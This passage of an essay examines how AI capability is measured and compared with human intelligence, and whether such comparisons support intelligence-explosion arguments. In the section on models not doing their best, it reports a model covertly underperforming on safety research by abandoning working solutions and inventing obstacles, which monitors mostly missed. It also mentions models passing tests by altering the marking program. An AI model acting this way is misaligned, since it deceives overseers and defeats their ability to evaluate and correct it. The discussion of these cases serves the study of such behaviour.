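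People can't be placed on this scale, even though its unit is human working time. A task's length is the time a successful person takes, or the time experts think one would take, so no number of hours marks the point where a model's horizon passes "the human horizon". Kinniment and colleagues still compare models with people directly, one kind of task at a time, and find that the best models usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation.

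#### Is a doubling always the same improvement?

A model with a four-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon, even though time itself has a ratio scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task from which models could do it, and compared this with how long the task takes people. Tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with each doubling in length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

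They also estimated each model's ability directly, as in the Rasch model, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published trend, and closer to it than the corrected time horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general ability at software tasks than of how long a task, in human time, a model can complete.

The choice of scale also determines whether progress looks steady or explosive. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, the best models improve linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues also found that capability predicts the logarithm of a model's time horizon well. By their formula, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the same progress is exponential when measured in hours.

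Lewis's *General capability* (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability is a good interval scale, which is a serious problem for claims about how fast models improve. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The rate of improvement depends on whether we count doublings or absolute gains, as it does for transistors on a chip. If we counted hours instead of doublings, even a constant doubling time would look like an acceleration.

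### Scoring many abilities separately

Another approach is to report a separate score for each ability, whether or not the scores are then combined. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses ten broad abilities from research on human intelligence, including reading and writing, mathematics, working memory, vision and speed. Each ability contributes up to 10% of a total, and a system that matched a well-educated adult on all ten would score 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

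GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on most, so it dominates GPT-4 on this profile. This is the strongest kind of evidence that AI programs have become more intelligent, because it doesn't depend on how the abilities are weighted. A comparison between GPT-5 and a person does depend on the weighting, because GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, which nearly everyone can do. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that made it much less useful than people would expect from its score.

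Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to avoid this problem by multiplying scores together in a weighted geometric mean. The index combines ten scores between 0 and 1, for qualities such as planning, memory and the ability to revise one's own methods. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on nine of them and 0.1 on the last, while another scores 0.75 on all ten. With equal weights, the first system has the higher ordinary average, 0.82 to 0.75, but the lower geometric mean, 0.72 to 0.75.

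Multiplying can penalize a single weakness too heavily, though. If we multiplied the scores for the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues chose, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, because neither could store long-term memories, and the total would show none of GPT-5's improvements. The choice of rule should depend on what a customer needs, since neither rule is a discovery about intelligence. Addition is better for finding a specialist, but a customer who needs every part of a job done adequately should prefer something closer to multiplication.

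Another weakness of benchmarks is that a score depends on which questions the test includes. Lexin Zhou and colleagues address this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2025) by rating every question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning, attention or specialist knowledge it demands. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores, whereas in factor analysis it can. A model's abilities on these scales also help predict how it will do on an unfamiliar question, because researchers can rate the question's demands before the model tries it. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks draw on abilities besides the one they are meant to test, as when a reasoning test also requires knowledge of obscure facts.

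Recent models are still much better at some tasks than others. The November 2026 tests included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on such tasks, but they remain weaker at them than at coding.

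In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models at Epoch AI on tasks from the institute's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that the institute expects of its employees. This was only one workplace, and its standard may be high. But AI had already proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which no Epoch employee had done. Anyone ranking the best AI systems against the institute's staff would have to decide how much weight to give proving theorems relative to writing reports.

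### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

In games, we can get a single number for each program without choosing a benchmark, by letting the programs play each other. The Elo system, which is used in chess, gives each player a rating, and the difference between two ratings determines the predicted result. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Some websites rate chatbots similarly, by asking people which of two answers they prefer.

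A rating of this kind assumes that if program A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half of its games, so all three get the same rating. The ratings then predict that each program has a 50% chance of winning any match, although one program in each pair wins 70% of the time.

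The ratings also depend on which other programs enter. Suppose that nine copies of C take part, and that they win half of their games against each other.

| Program | Games won, one copy of C | Games won, nine copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 34% |
| B | 50% | 66% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

B now has the highest rating and A the lowest, although neither program has changed and A still beats B 70% of the time. David Balduzzi and colleagues pointed out both problems in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* in 2018. They cited a real cycle among three Go programs and proposed giving each program extra numbers to describe which kinds of opponent it does well against.

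In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by getting it to lose large groups of stones, but it played so badly otherwise that human amateurs could beat it easily. The results form a cycle in which amateurs beat the program, the program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. The program's wins against KataGo therefore don't show that it was the best Go player in the world.

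Ratings can still be useful when there are cycles. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues studied a range of games and found that each had a clear direction of increasing skill, but also many cycles among players of similar skill. Cycles were most common at middling levels and became rarer near perfect play. Many games are therefore shaped like a spinning top, with skill as the height and the variety of styles as the width. A strong player beats a weak one whatever their styles, so ratings predict the winner well when the gap in skill is large. When the gap is small, which of two programs is better may depend on the opponent.

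Language models do a much wider range of tasks than Go programs. If we compare models in pairs by counting the tasks at which each does better, we can get the same kind of cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. An index such as Epoch AI's can't produce a cycle, because it gives each model a single number. A cycle in the underlying results would show up only as errors in predicting those results.

### When a model doesn't do its best

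All these measures record what a model did, which may differ from what it could have done. Models sometimes score too high by passing a test without doing the task, for example by changing the marking program, so METR checks suspicious attempts by hand. METR also chooses how much time and which tools a model gets, and a poor choice of either can make the score too low.

A model may also perform below its ability. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did this on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles, so they gave it matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research on making AI more capable, but about 10% when it was described as safety research.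 An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but it did not find the exact cause, and its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour. Macphail raised the same difficulty about animals, since a rat that could solve a puzzle may ignore it because it isn't hungry. An experimenter can keep food from the rat for a few hours and try again, but nobody yet knows how to make sure that a model is performing as well as it can.

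Because OpenAI used matched tasks, it could tell that the model's ability was not the problem. This would be much harder to tell from a table of scores alone. Ho and colleagues' formula can account for a low score only by rating the benchmark as harder or the model as less capable, and it treats the remainder as error. If one safety benchmark contained such tasks, GPT-6 Astra's low score on it would look much like the Claude models' low scores on GeoBench, as though the model were weak at that kind of work.

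## If intelligence has many dimensions, is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

A language model that matches skilled people at coding but designs useless AI evaluations is hard to rank above or below humans. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. If he is right, the comparative definition is meaningless too.

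Kelly complains that people picture intelligence as a line, like loudness in decibels, with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other. He prefers to picture a space of possible minds. Each mind is a different mixture of deduction, spatial logic, short-term memory and many other kinds of thinking, each with its own continuum. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond us, but much of the rest of its thinking is dimmer than ours. Kelly challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says that scientists have not found any such order. The evidence for a rough ranking of some primates does little to rank these eight.

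### From many dimensions to no comparison

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. Felten leaves open Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions, but says it is simply incorrect that "smarter than humans" would then mean nothing.

Felten's counterexample comes from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit, which are different skills. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is far better than he is at all of them, and is therefore vastly better at the job. This kind of comparison, called dominance, doesn't require combining the skills into a single scale.

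The example refutes Kelly's inference. Kelly also seems to understand the comparison he calls meaningless, because he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction could be true or false, and it describes fairly exactly what a machine would have to do to be smarter than us.

Kelly's better argument is that nobody will build such a machine. He says engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun us, outlift us and cut more precisely, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

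Trade-offs limit what a designer can do with fixed resources, however, and a machine may have more resources than we do. Suppose a designer has 10 points to divide between two abilities. A specialist could reach (10, 0) and a generalist (5, 5). A designer with 30 points could build a generalist at (15, 15), which beats anything the first designer could make at both abilities. A 30-point specialist would still beat that generalist at one ability, but Felten says superintelligence "only needs to outperform us".

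Trade-offs could still determine which machines people choose to build. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, describes imaginary systems with social, spatial and scientific abilities, and multiplies the three levels to get each system's power. If (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. The most lopsided system is the most powerful, even though multiplication penalises weaknesses. These effort levels are invented, but if the real ones are similar, people may build many machines that far exceed us at a few things before they build one that exceeds us at everything. Felten likewise expects machines to pass us in one dimension after another, with no single date on which they become smarter.

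### Comparisons that allow exceptions

Most of Kelly's critics think that one mind can be smarter than another without being better on every dimension. The computer scientist Stuart Russell grants that comparing the intelligence of AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine is "quite meaningless". But in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, adapted from his 2019 book, he argues that Kelly's reasoning would also make it meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, even for sequences of digits.

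Russell chose a doubtful example, since people who practised as much as the chimpanzee Ayumu could match its accuracy. But Kelly's squirrel supports the same point. If one outstanding ability ruled out a comparison, we couldn't say that a person is smarter than a squirrel, and most people would sooner reject Kelly's argument than give up that judgement. Russell's reply shows that the ordinary meaning of "smarter" tolerates some exceptions, though not how many.

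On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares intelligence to physical strength. He says there may be no objective answer to whether Mike Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might win at boxing while the other lifts more. Insisting on an answer would require more precision than the word has. But he says we should stop talking about "strength" altogether if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither had anything to do with winning fights.

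We can apply the same test to "intelligence". Among people, mental abilities are correlated, but loosely. Alexander reports that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test, which is around the top 1% but probably lower than the scores of some professors at the local university. The correlation is weaker still when we compare people with machines. A person with GPT-5's mathematical ability could almost certainly form new long-term memories, but GPT-5 could not. Alexander notes that newer language models have improved on both the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, so the word is fairly useful for comparing one model with the next. By his test, it should be less useful for comparing a model with a person.

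#### Larger than human

*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, from the newsletter *AGI Friday*, compares intelligence with size. It quotes *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a satirical paper arguing that no machine could be larger than a human. Its argument is that "larger" might mean taller, heavier or greater in volume, so any machine will surely be larger than us by some measures and smaller by others.

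A container ship is obviously larger than a person, and the joke works because the ship exceeds us on every measure anyone would think of using. A stepladder can be taller than its owner but weigh much less, so it isn't clear which is larger. That doesn't make the ship's case any less clear. A word with many dimensions can therefore have clear cases, but the comparison doesn't show whether future machines will exceed humans on every measure, as the ship does, or only on some, as the stepladder does.

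The newsletter accepts that current AI is closer to a ladder, and that adult humans don't beat chimpanzees in every way. It proposes saying that AI has reached general intelligence once we can no longer find ways in which it is less capable than we are. The date may be hard to identify, just as we can't name the day a growing baby becomes smarter than a chimpanzee.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped develop this argument, expects AI systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb to us, however skilled they become. He adds that they may learn to avoid situations that expose these weaknesses, much as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room. A system could then have a serious weakness that rarely affects what it achieves.

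#### Better at two thousand things

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think machines could far outclass us even without a single scale of intelligence. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they agree with critics such as the computer scientist Ernest Davis that no such scale exists, and add that gains in intelligence may not always bring matching gains in power.

*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a composer whose sister writes better novels. There is no obvious way to decide which of them is smarter. But if the composer is better at one thing and the sister at two thousand, the supplement argues, it becomes silly to insist that they are equally smart.

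A count of skills depends on how we divide them. Someone defending the composer could list string quartets, film scores and marches as separate skills, and keep dividing until music alone made up two thousand skills. The count means something only if the listed skills are about equally broad and important.

A cycle takes more systems, though, if "smarter" requires an overwhelming majority of skills rather than a bare one. If it means "better at two skills out of three", three systems are enough. If it means "better at 2,000 skills out of 2,001", a cycle needs at least 2,001 systems. This is because the level of any one skill can't rise at every step around a cycle and end where it began, so each skill has to be an exception at least once, and each comparison allows only one exception. In practice, we could treat such a large majority almost like dominance.

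Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the count for their main argument. They say we don't need to work out precise intelligence levels for ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies, only to see that AI is improving at an ever-wider range of skills and will eventually surpass us at those of immense practical importance. This is sensible, but it relies on a list of important skills, so they have in effect replaced the comparative definition with a domain definition.

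### Strange intelligence

Lists of skills are the target of the most careful recent case against a single scale, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, both philosophers, define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The rest of their argument goes roughly like this:

1. There are very many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
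2. There is no correct way to divide these into a list, or to decide how much each should count.
3. So any single score for intelligence depends on arbitrary choices.

Suppose someone lists every kind of task, weights each one and calculates that a system's intelligence is 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say there will always be another model, about as plausible, that gives a very different result.

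In their view, using humans as the standard doesn't solve the problem, partly because the standard keeps moving. People regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it. Similarly, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But he thinks they still can't learn from experience.

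The human standard also favours whatever we happen to be good at. Our plans fail almost at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space. We can't sense electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that calling a language model stupid for failing at something we find easy may be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for our poor echolocation.

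They call minds that work like ours "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence may exceed us in one field, fall short in another and make mistakes few people would, even in its best field. An image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people who see optical illusions, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. For the same reason, a high IQ test score doesn't show that a model has the other abilities we would expect in a person with that score.

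#### Does the argument defeat dominance?

The second step of the argument makes separate claims about weights and lists. The claim about weights doesn't undermine dominance, because dominance doesn't depend on weights.

A machine can also count as smarter than a person when it is behind on some abilities. Suppose it is 3 points ahead on nine abilities and 2 points behind on a tenth, and that we can compare points across abilities. The person scores higher overall only if the tenth ability gets more than 60% of the total weight. If no reasonable weighting gives it that much, the machine scores higher under every reasonable weighting, even though the choice among them is arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use this kind of reasoning when they grant that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric".

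The claim about lists is more damaging. Suppose a machine beats a person at language, mathematics and memory, and we then split memory into memory for facts and memory for places. The original memory score is the average of the two.

| | Language | Mathematics | Memory (average) | Memory for facts | Memory for places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 8 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Person | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

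The machine dominates the person on the first three abilities, but it no longer does once we replace the average with its two parts, even though neither mind has changed. Splitting an ability into parts can leave the two unranked, but it can't reverse their order, because the person can't be better at both parts and worse on average. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other when the list includes every environment that a computer could simulate.

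A reader commenting on Felten's post pointed out that we know what skills a centre fielder needs, and asked whether we understand intelligence equally well.

We could answer by specifying the list of tasks we mean. A bias towards human tasks is less of a fault in a comparison with humans than in a general theory of intelligence. "Better than people at the things people use their minds for" is a fair standard for a machine that might do those things in our place. Anyone who uses this standard has to spell out what those things are and how finely to divide them, but other people can then check the claim. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument therefore defeats single scores, rankings of evenly mixed profiles and claims of superiority at every possible task, but not claims of dominance over a stated list.

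They doubt that any machine will achieve even that. They expect us to keep some advantages as long as AI systems are built differently from us. I find this less convincing than their argument about scales. A different design is a good reason to expect a machine's strengths and weaknesses to differ from ours, but not to expect its weakest ability to stay below ours.

### Is human intelligence general?

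The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public argument in December 2025 between two of the best-known people in AI about whether even humans have general intelligence. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which he said people are terrible at compared with computers because our memories can't hold enough possible sequences of moves.

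Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he describes brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He is more struck that people invented chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, than by how badly they play it.

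LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximate Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, so we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

Hassabis's kind of generality does little to help us rank systems on a single scale. Given unlimited time, memory and data, any system that is general in his sense could learn whatever any other could, so none would be smarter than another. To rank them, we have to limit those resources, and which system then does better may depend on the task. Kelly similarly points out that under universal computation, all computers are equivalent only if we ignore how long they take.

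LeCun's position doesn't help Kelly much either. LeCun's claim that people are bad at chess depends on comparing them with machines. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with the idea of an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. So a person can deny that general intelligence exists and still describe a machine that would be better than us, task by task, although someone again has to decide which tasks are important.

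### Two ways to read the same results

Disagreements like this one often persist even when both sides have the same evidence. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace them to two views of intelligence. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that scientists can discover and use to rank different systems. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, and that ranking different kinds of system is a mistake. Many researchers fall between these views. For example, a researcher can believe in a single underlying capacity and still test each ability separately because nobody yet has a good overall measure.

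| Result | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models do better on many tests | They are converging on general intelligence | Developers have optimised models for those tests |
| An ability suddenly appears in larger models | A real leap in reasoning | Often a product of how researchers score the test |
| A model fails at something people find easy | A gap that better engineering or more training can close | A sign that it works in a fundamentally different way |

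A simple example illustrates the pluralist reading of sudden abilities. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right. As its accuracy on each step rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, its chance of solving the whole problem rises from about 1% to 3%, 11% and 35%. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in the test score. But the model really can solve many more problems than before, so the scoring doesn't fully explain the change.

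More evidence could settle some of these disputes. For example, if a weakness disappears when developers train the same kind of model for longer, it was probably not a fundamental mismatch.

Other disputes are harder to settle. Pluralists point to desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where animals can use landmarks. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a route, in different ways. Strict pluralists reply that the ants are not planning a route at all, and that observers impose this description on them. They likewise doubt that a language model that produces correct sums is "doing arithmetic" as we do.

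Unlike the mere claim that intelligence has many dimensions, this view would imply Kelly's conclusion. If people and machines never do the same thing, we can't say that a machine is better than a person on any dimension, let alone on all of them. But Kelly can't accept this view, because he says squirrels exceed us at one kind of memory and machines already exceed us at arithmetic.

Strict pluralism also has a serious drawback. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligent, nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word distinguishes almost nothing. And some comparisons between people and machines don't depend on how either works. If an accountant and a program both add the same thousand columns of figures, we can count how many totals each gets right, whatever we call what the program did.

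### Which comparisons survive?

The next table shows which comparisons each view leaves room for, even where its supporters would prefer not to make them.

| Comparison | Realism | Many dimensions, with no correct list or weights | Strict pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system has improved on its earlier self at everything tested | Yes | Yes, for the abilities tested | Perhaps, if it still does the same job in the same environment |
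| A machine is better than people at everything on a stated list | Yes | Yes, for that list | No, though we can count correct results |
| A machine is better at nearly everything on the list | Yes | Yes, if all reasonable weightings agree | No |
| A machine is much better at some things and much worse at others | In principle, given the right measure | No | No |

The best current AI systems still belong in the last row. A realist who wants to call them smarter or less smart than humans has to produce the right measure, and nobody has done so. If these systems move up to the third or second row, many more people will be able to agree that they are smarter than us, but only after agreeing on a list. The comparative definition is supposed to let people say "more intelligent than humans" before they have a theory of intelligence, but neither realists nor people who rely on a list can do that.

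## Does "more intelligent" support the argument for an intelligence explosion?

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on a very long list of abilities, because his ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it can design a better machine than we can, and that machine can design a better one still. A machine that was merely "more intelligent than humans" might never start this process, because it could be better than us at most things but worse at designing machines.

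Chalmers sets out the reasoning in smaller steps, so it is easier to see what else it needs.

### From AI+ to AI++

Chalmers argues that AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, will lead to the far more intelligent AI++. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Each machine after AI₁ is the work of the one before it and is at least δ more intelligent than its creator. The argument then goes like this:

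1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. If there is an AIₙ, it will create an AIₙ₊₁, unless something intervenes.
3. If the series continues without end, it will reach AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, there will be AI++, unless something intervenes.

A war, an energy shortage, or a decision not to build the next machine might prevent an intelligence explosion. Chalmers thinks lack of motivation is the most likely of these obstacles.

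The first step is true by definition, but the next two need more than a ranking. The second step compares the sizes of gaps, which requires an interval scale.

The third step also assumes that the gaps add up. Chalmers grants that someone could deny that steps of size δ would ever reach AI++, however many there were. To rule this out, he suggests making δ a ratio and defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, but this requires measuring intelligence on a ratio scale. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the 49th generation passes that mark.

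The second step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the best machine it can design must be at least 10% more intelligent than the best its creator could design.

### Growth below a ceiling

Chalmers notes that the thesis could fail if a 10% gain in one generation yields only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this series with two others that also start at 100.

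| Gain in each generation | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 110 | 121 | 133.1 | 161.1 | Passes 10,000 in the 49th generation |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 110 | 115.5 | 118.4 | 120.6 | Never reaches 122 |
| 10% divided by the number of the generation | 110 | 115.5 | 119.4 | 124.8 | Passes 10,000 after about 60 billion billion generations |

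In every row, each machine is more intelligent than the one before it, and the sequence never ends. But in the second row, intelligence stays below a ceiling about 21% above its starting level. The third row has no ceiling, but intelligence grows too slowly for that to make a practical difference within the lifetime of the universe.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of exponentially shrinking gains reaches a limit. In his reply to critics, Chalmers pointed out that his definition excludes such a series because it requires every gain to be at least δ. But we then need a reason to expect machines to keep making gains of that size, and Chalmers offers the proportionality thesis. He thinks his argument may depend largely on that thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 articles he was answering focused on it.

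Whether the thesis is true can also depend on the scale. Chalmers says that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Rescaling can also make a failing argument work. In the second row of the table, the gap between the machines and their ceiling roughly halves in each generation. If we instead measure intelligence as 1 divided by that gap, in units that put the starting point at 1, the scores become 1, 1.9, 3.6, 7.2, 14 and 28. The series that was levelling off now nearly doubles each generation.

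Chalmers answers that we should consider only measures of intelligence that fit our intuitive ones well enough for the argument's conclusion to describe a machine far more intelligent than we are. This excludes absurd scales, but our intuitions are too coarse to choose among the rest. Most people would agree that a human is further in intelligence from a mouse than from another human, but few have any view on whether the fifth machine in the series improved on the fourth by 0.6% or by 100%.

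We could instead define the goal by what a machine can do. Genewein and colleagues, for example, set the bar for ASI at outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Whether a machine meets that bar doesn't depend on which intelligence scale we use, or whether we use one at all. But we still couldn't use the size of past gains to predict that later machines will meet it, because the size of a gain depends on the scale.

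### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers knew that some readers would reject a single measure of intelligence, so he also gives a version of the argument that doesn't use one. It needs two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself. His example is programming ability, since better programmers can write programs that are better at programming. H is a capacity we care about, such as the ability to do science.

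G′ is the highest level of G that a system can create in another system. G is self-amplifying if we can create a system with more G than we have, and if G "strictly tracks" G′ in the systems that follow. Strict tracking means that whenever one system has more G than another, its G′ is greater by at least the same ratio. Suppose our programming ability is 100 and the best programmer we can build scores 110. That machine has 1.1 times our G, so under strict tracking it can build one with at least 1.1 × 110, or 121. The next can build one with at least 133.1, and so on without limit.

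H can grow much more slowly than G, as long as G "loosely tracks" H, which means that for any level of H there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. If H rises by one point each time G becomes ten times larger, G tracks H loosely but not strictly, and H will still pass any given level, although it may take a long time. If H levels off at 5 however high G goes, G doesn't track H even loosely, and programming ability could explode without scientific ability improving past that point.

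Chalmers weakens these conditions. G has to track H only within one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to get far beyond human level. G can also track the ability to create systems with H, instead of H itself. For example, a brilliant designer may be unhappy but still able to design happy machines.

Someone who uses this argument no longer has to show that intelligence is one thing, but they need evidence that we can build systems with more G than ours, that G strictly tracks G′ for enough generations, and that G at least loosely tracks the H in question. The first claim is the easiest to support, since the best models already match or beat skilled people at many coding tasks. The second is the proportionality thesis applied to one capacity. It still compares ratios, so G needs a ratio scale even though intelligence no longer does. The third is in doubt for abilities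 that are hard to score, because recent models are still much weaker at these than at coding.

### Does a fast explosion need a single dimension?

Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, expects a machine that reaches human level to go far beyond it within a few years at most, and possibly within hours. In his model, the growth rate of intelligence equals "optimisation power", the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further gain requires. He considers a case where the machine does the work itself, so optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time, which is 18 months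 in Bostrom's example.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) objects that these equations treat intelligence as a single quantity and that the prediction of a fast rise depends heavily on this. Processing speed and memory are single quantities, but we don't know how they relate to intelligence. Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, also argues that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between a mouse and a human, so AI should cross the smaller gap quickly. Davis accepts the comparison but argues that the smaller gap could take longer to cross, because we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities that everyone shares.

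Rob Bensinger replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that the single quantity is only a toy model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the reply. Bostrom called his equations illustrations and wrote that one could represent a mind as a profile of many abilities. He also doubted that a single score would be very informative, writing that if we learned an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do.

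Bensinger finds Chalmers's argument from programming ability more plausible than an argument from intelligence. He would ask whether the first superintelligence is likely to come from a system that improves itself, whether its progress will accelerate or keep stalling, whether other abilities will follow, and how fast all this will happen.

The reply rebuts the charge that an explosion is impossible without a single dimension. It gives less support to Bostrom's timetable, because we can't use an equation that is only an illustration to decide whether to expect months or decades. Bensinger defends vague quantities with the example of a Sumerian merchant who predicts, soon after the invention of writing, that "society's knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. The merchant is broadly right even though he can't measure knowledge, but he could not have predicted whether the rise would take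 fifty years or five thousand.

Davis also argues that speed alone changes little, since a slower machine can do whatever a faster one does if we are willing to wait. Bensinger answers that the wait matters. A scientist who thought a million times faster than a human could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, though building a particle accelerator might still take just as long.

Speed also makes it hard to say what would explode. Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources increase rapidly, from an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of minds running on computers. If everything in it speeds up equally, its members notice nothing, because their clocks and neighbours have sped up too. People outside soon can't follow what is happening, and eventually the society may look to them like random noise, as perfectly compressed data does. Hutter asks whether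 an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one. Chalmers expects that some processes would not speed up, so the members would have something to compare themselves with. He would leave it to stipulation which improvements count as gains in intelligence.

### "Betterness" and superteachers

Robin Hanson doubts that "intelligence" refers to anything specific enough to support the argument for an intelligence explosion. In a blog post, he imagines someone who discovers a theory of "betterness", uses it to become a better person, improves the theory, and soon makes everything else better. We don't expect this to happen, because "better" sums up many separate improvements to things like shoes, vaccines and laws, with no common method behind them. Hanson thinks "intelligent" sums up many separate abilities in much the same way.

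Chalmers heard a similar parody from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts that proportionality holds here. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns.

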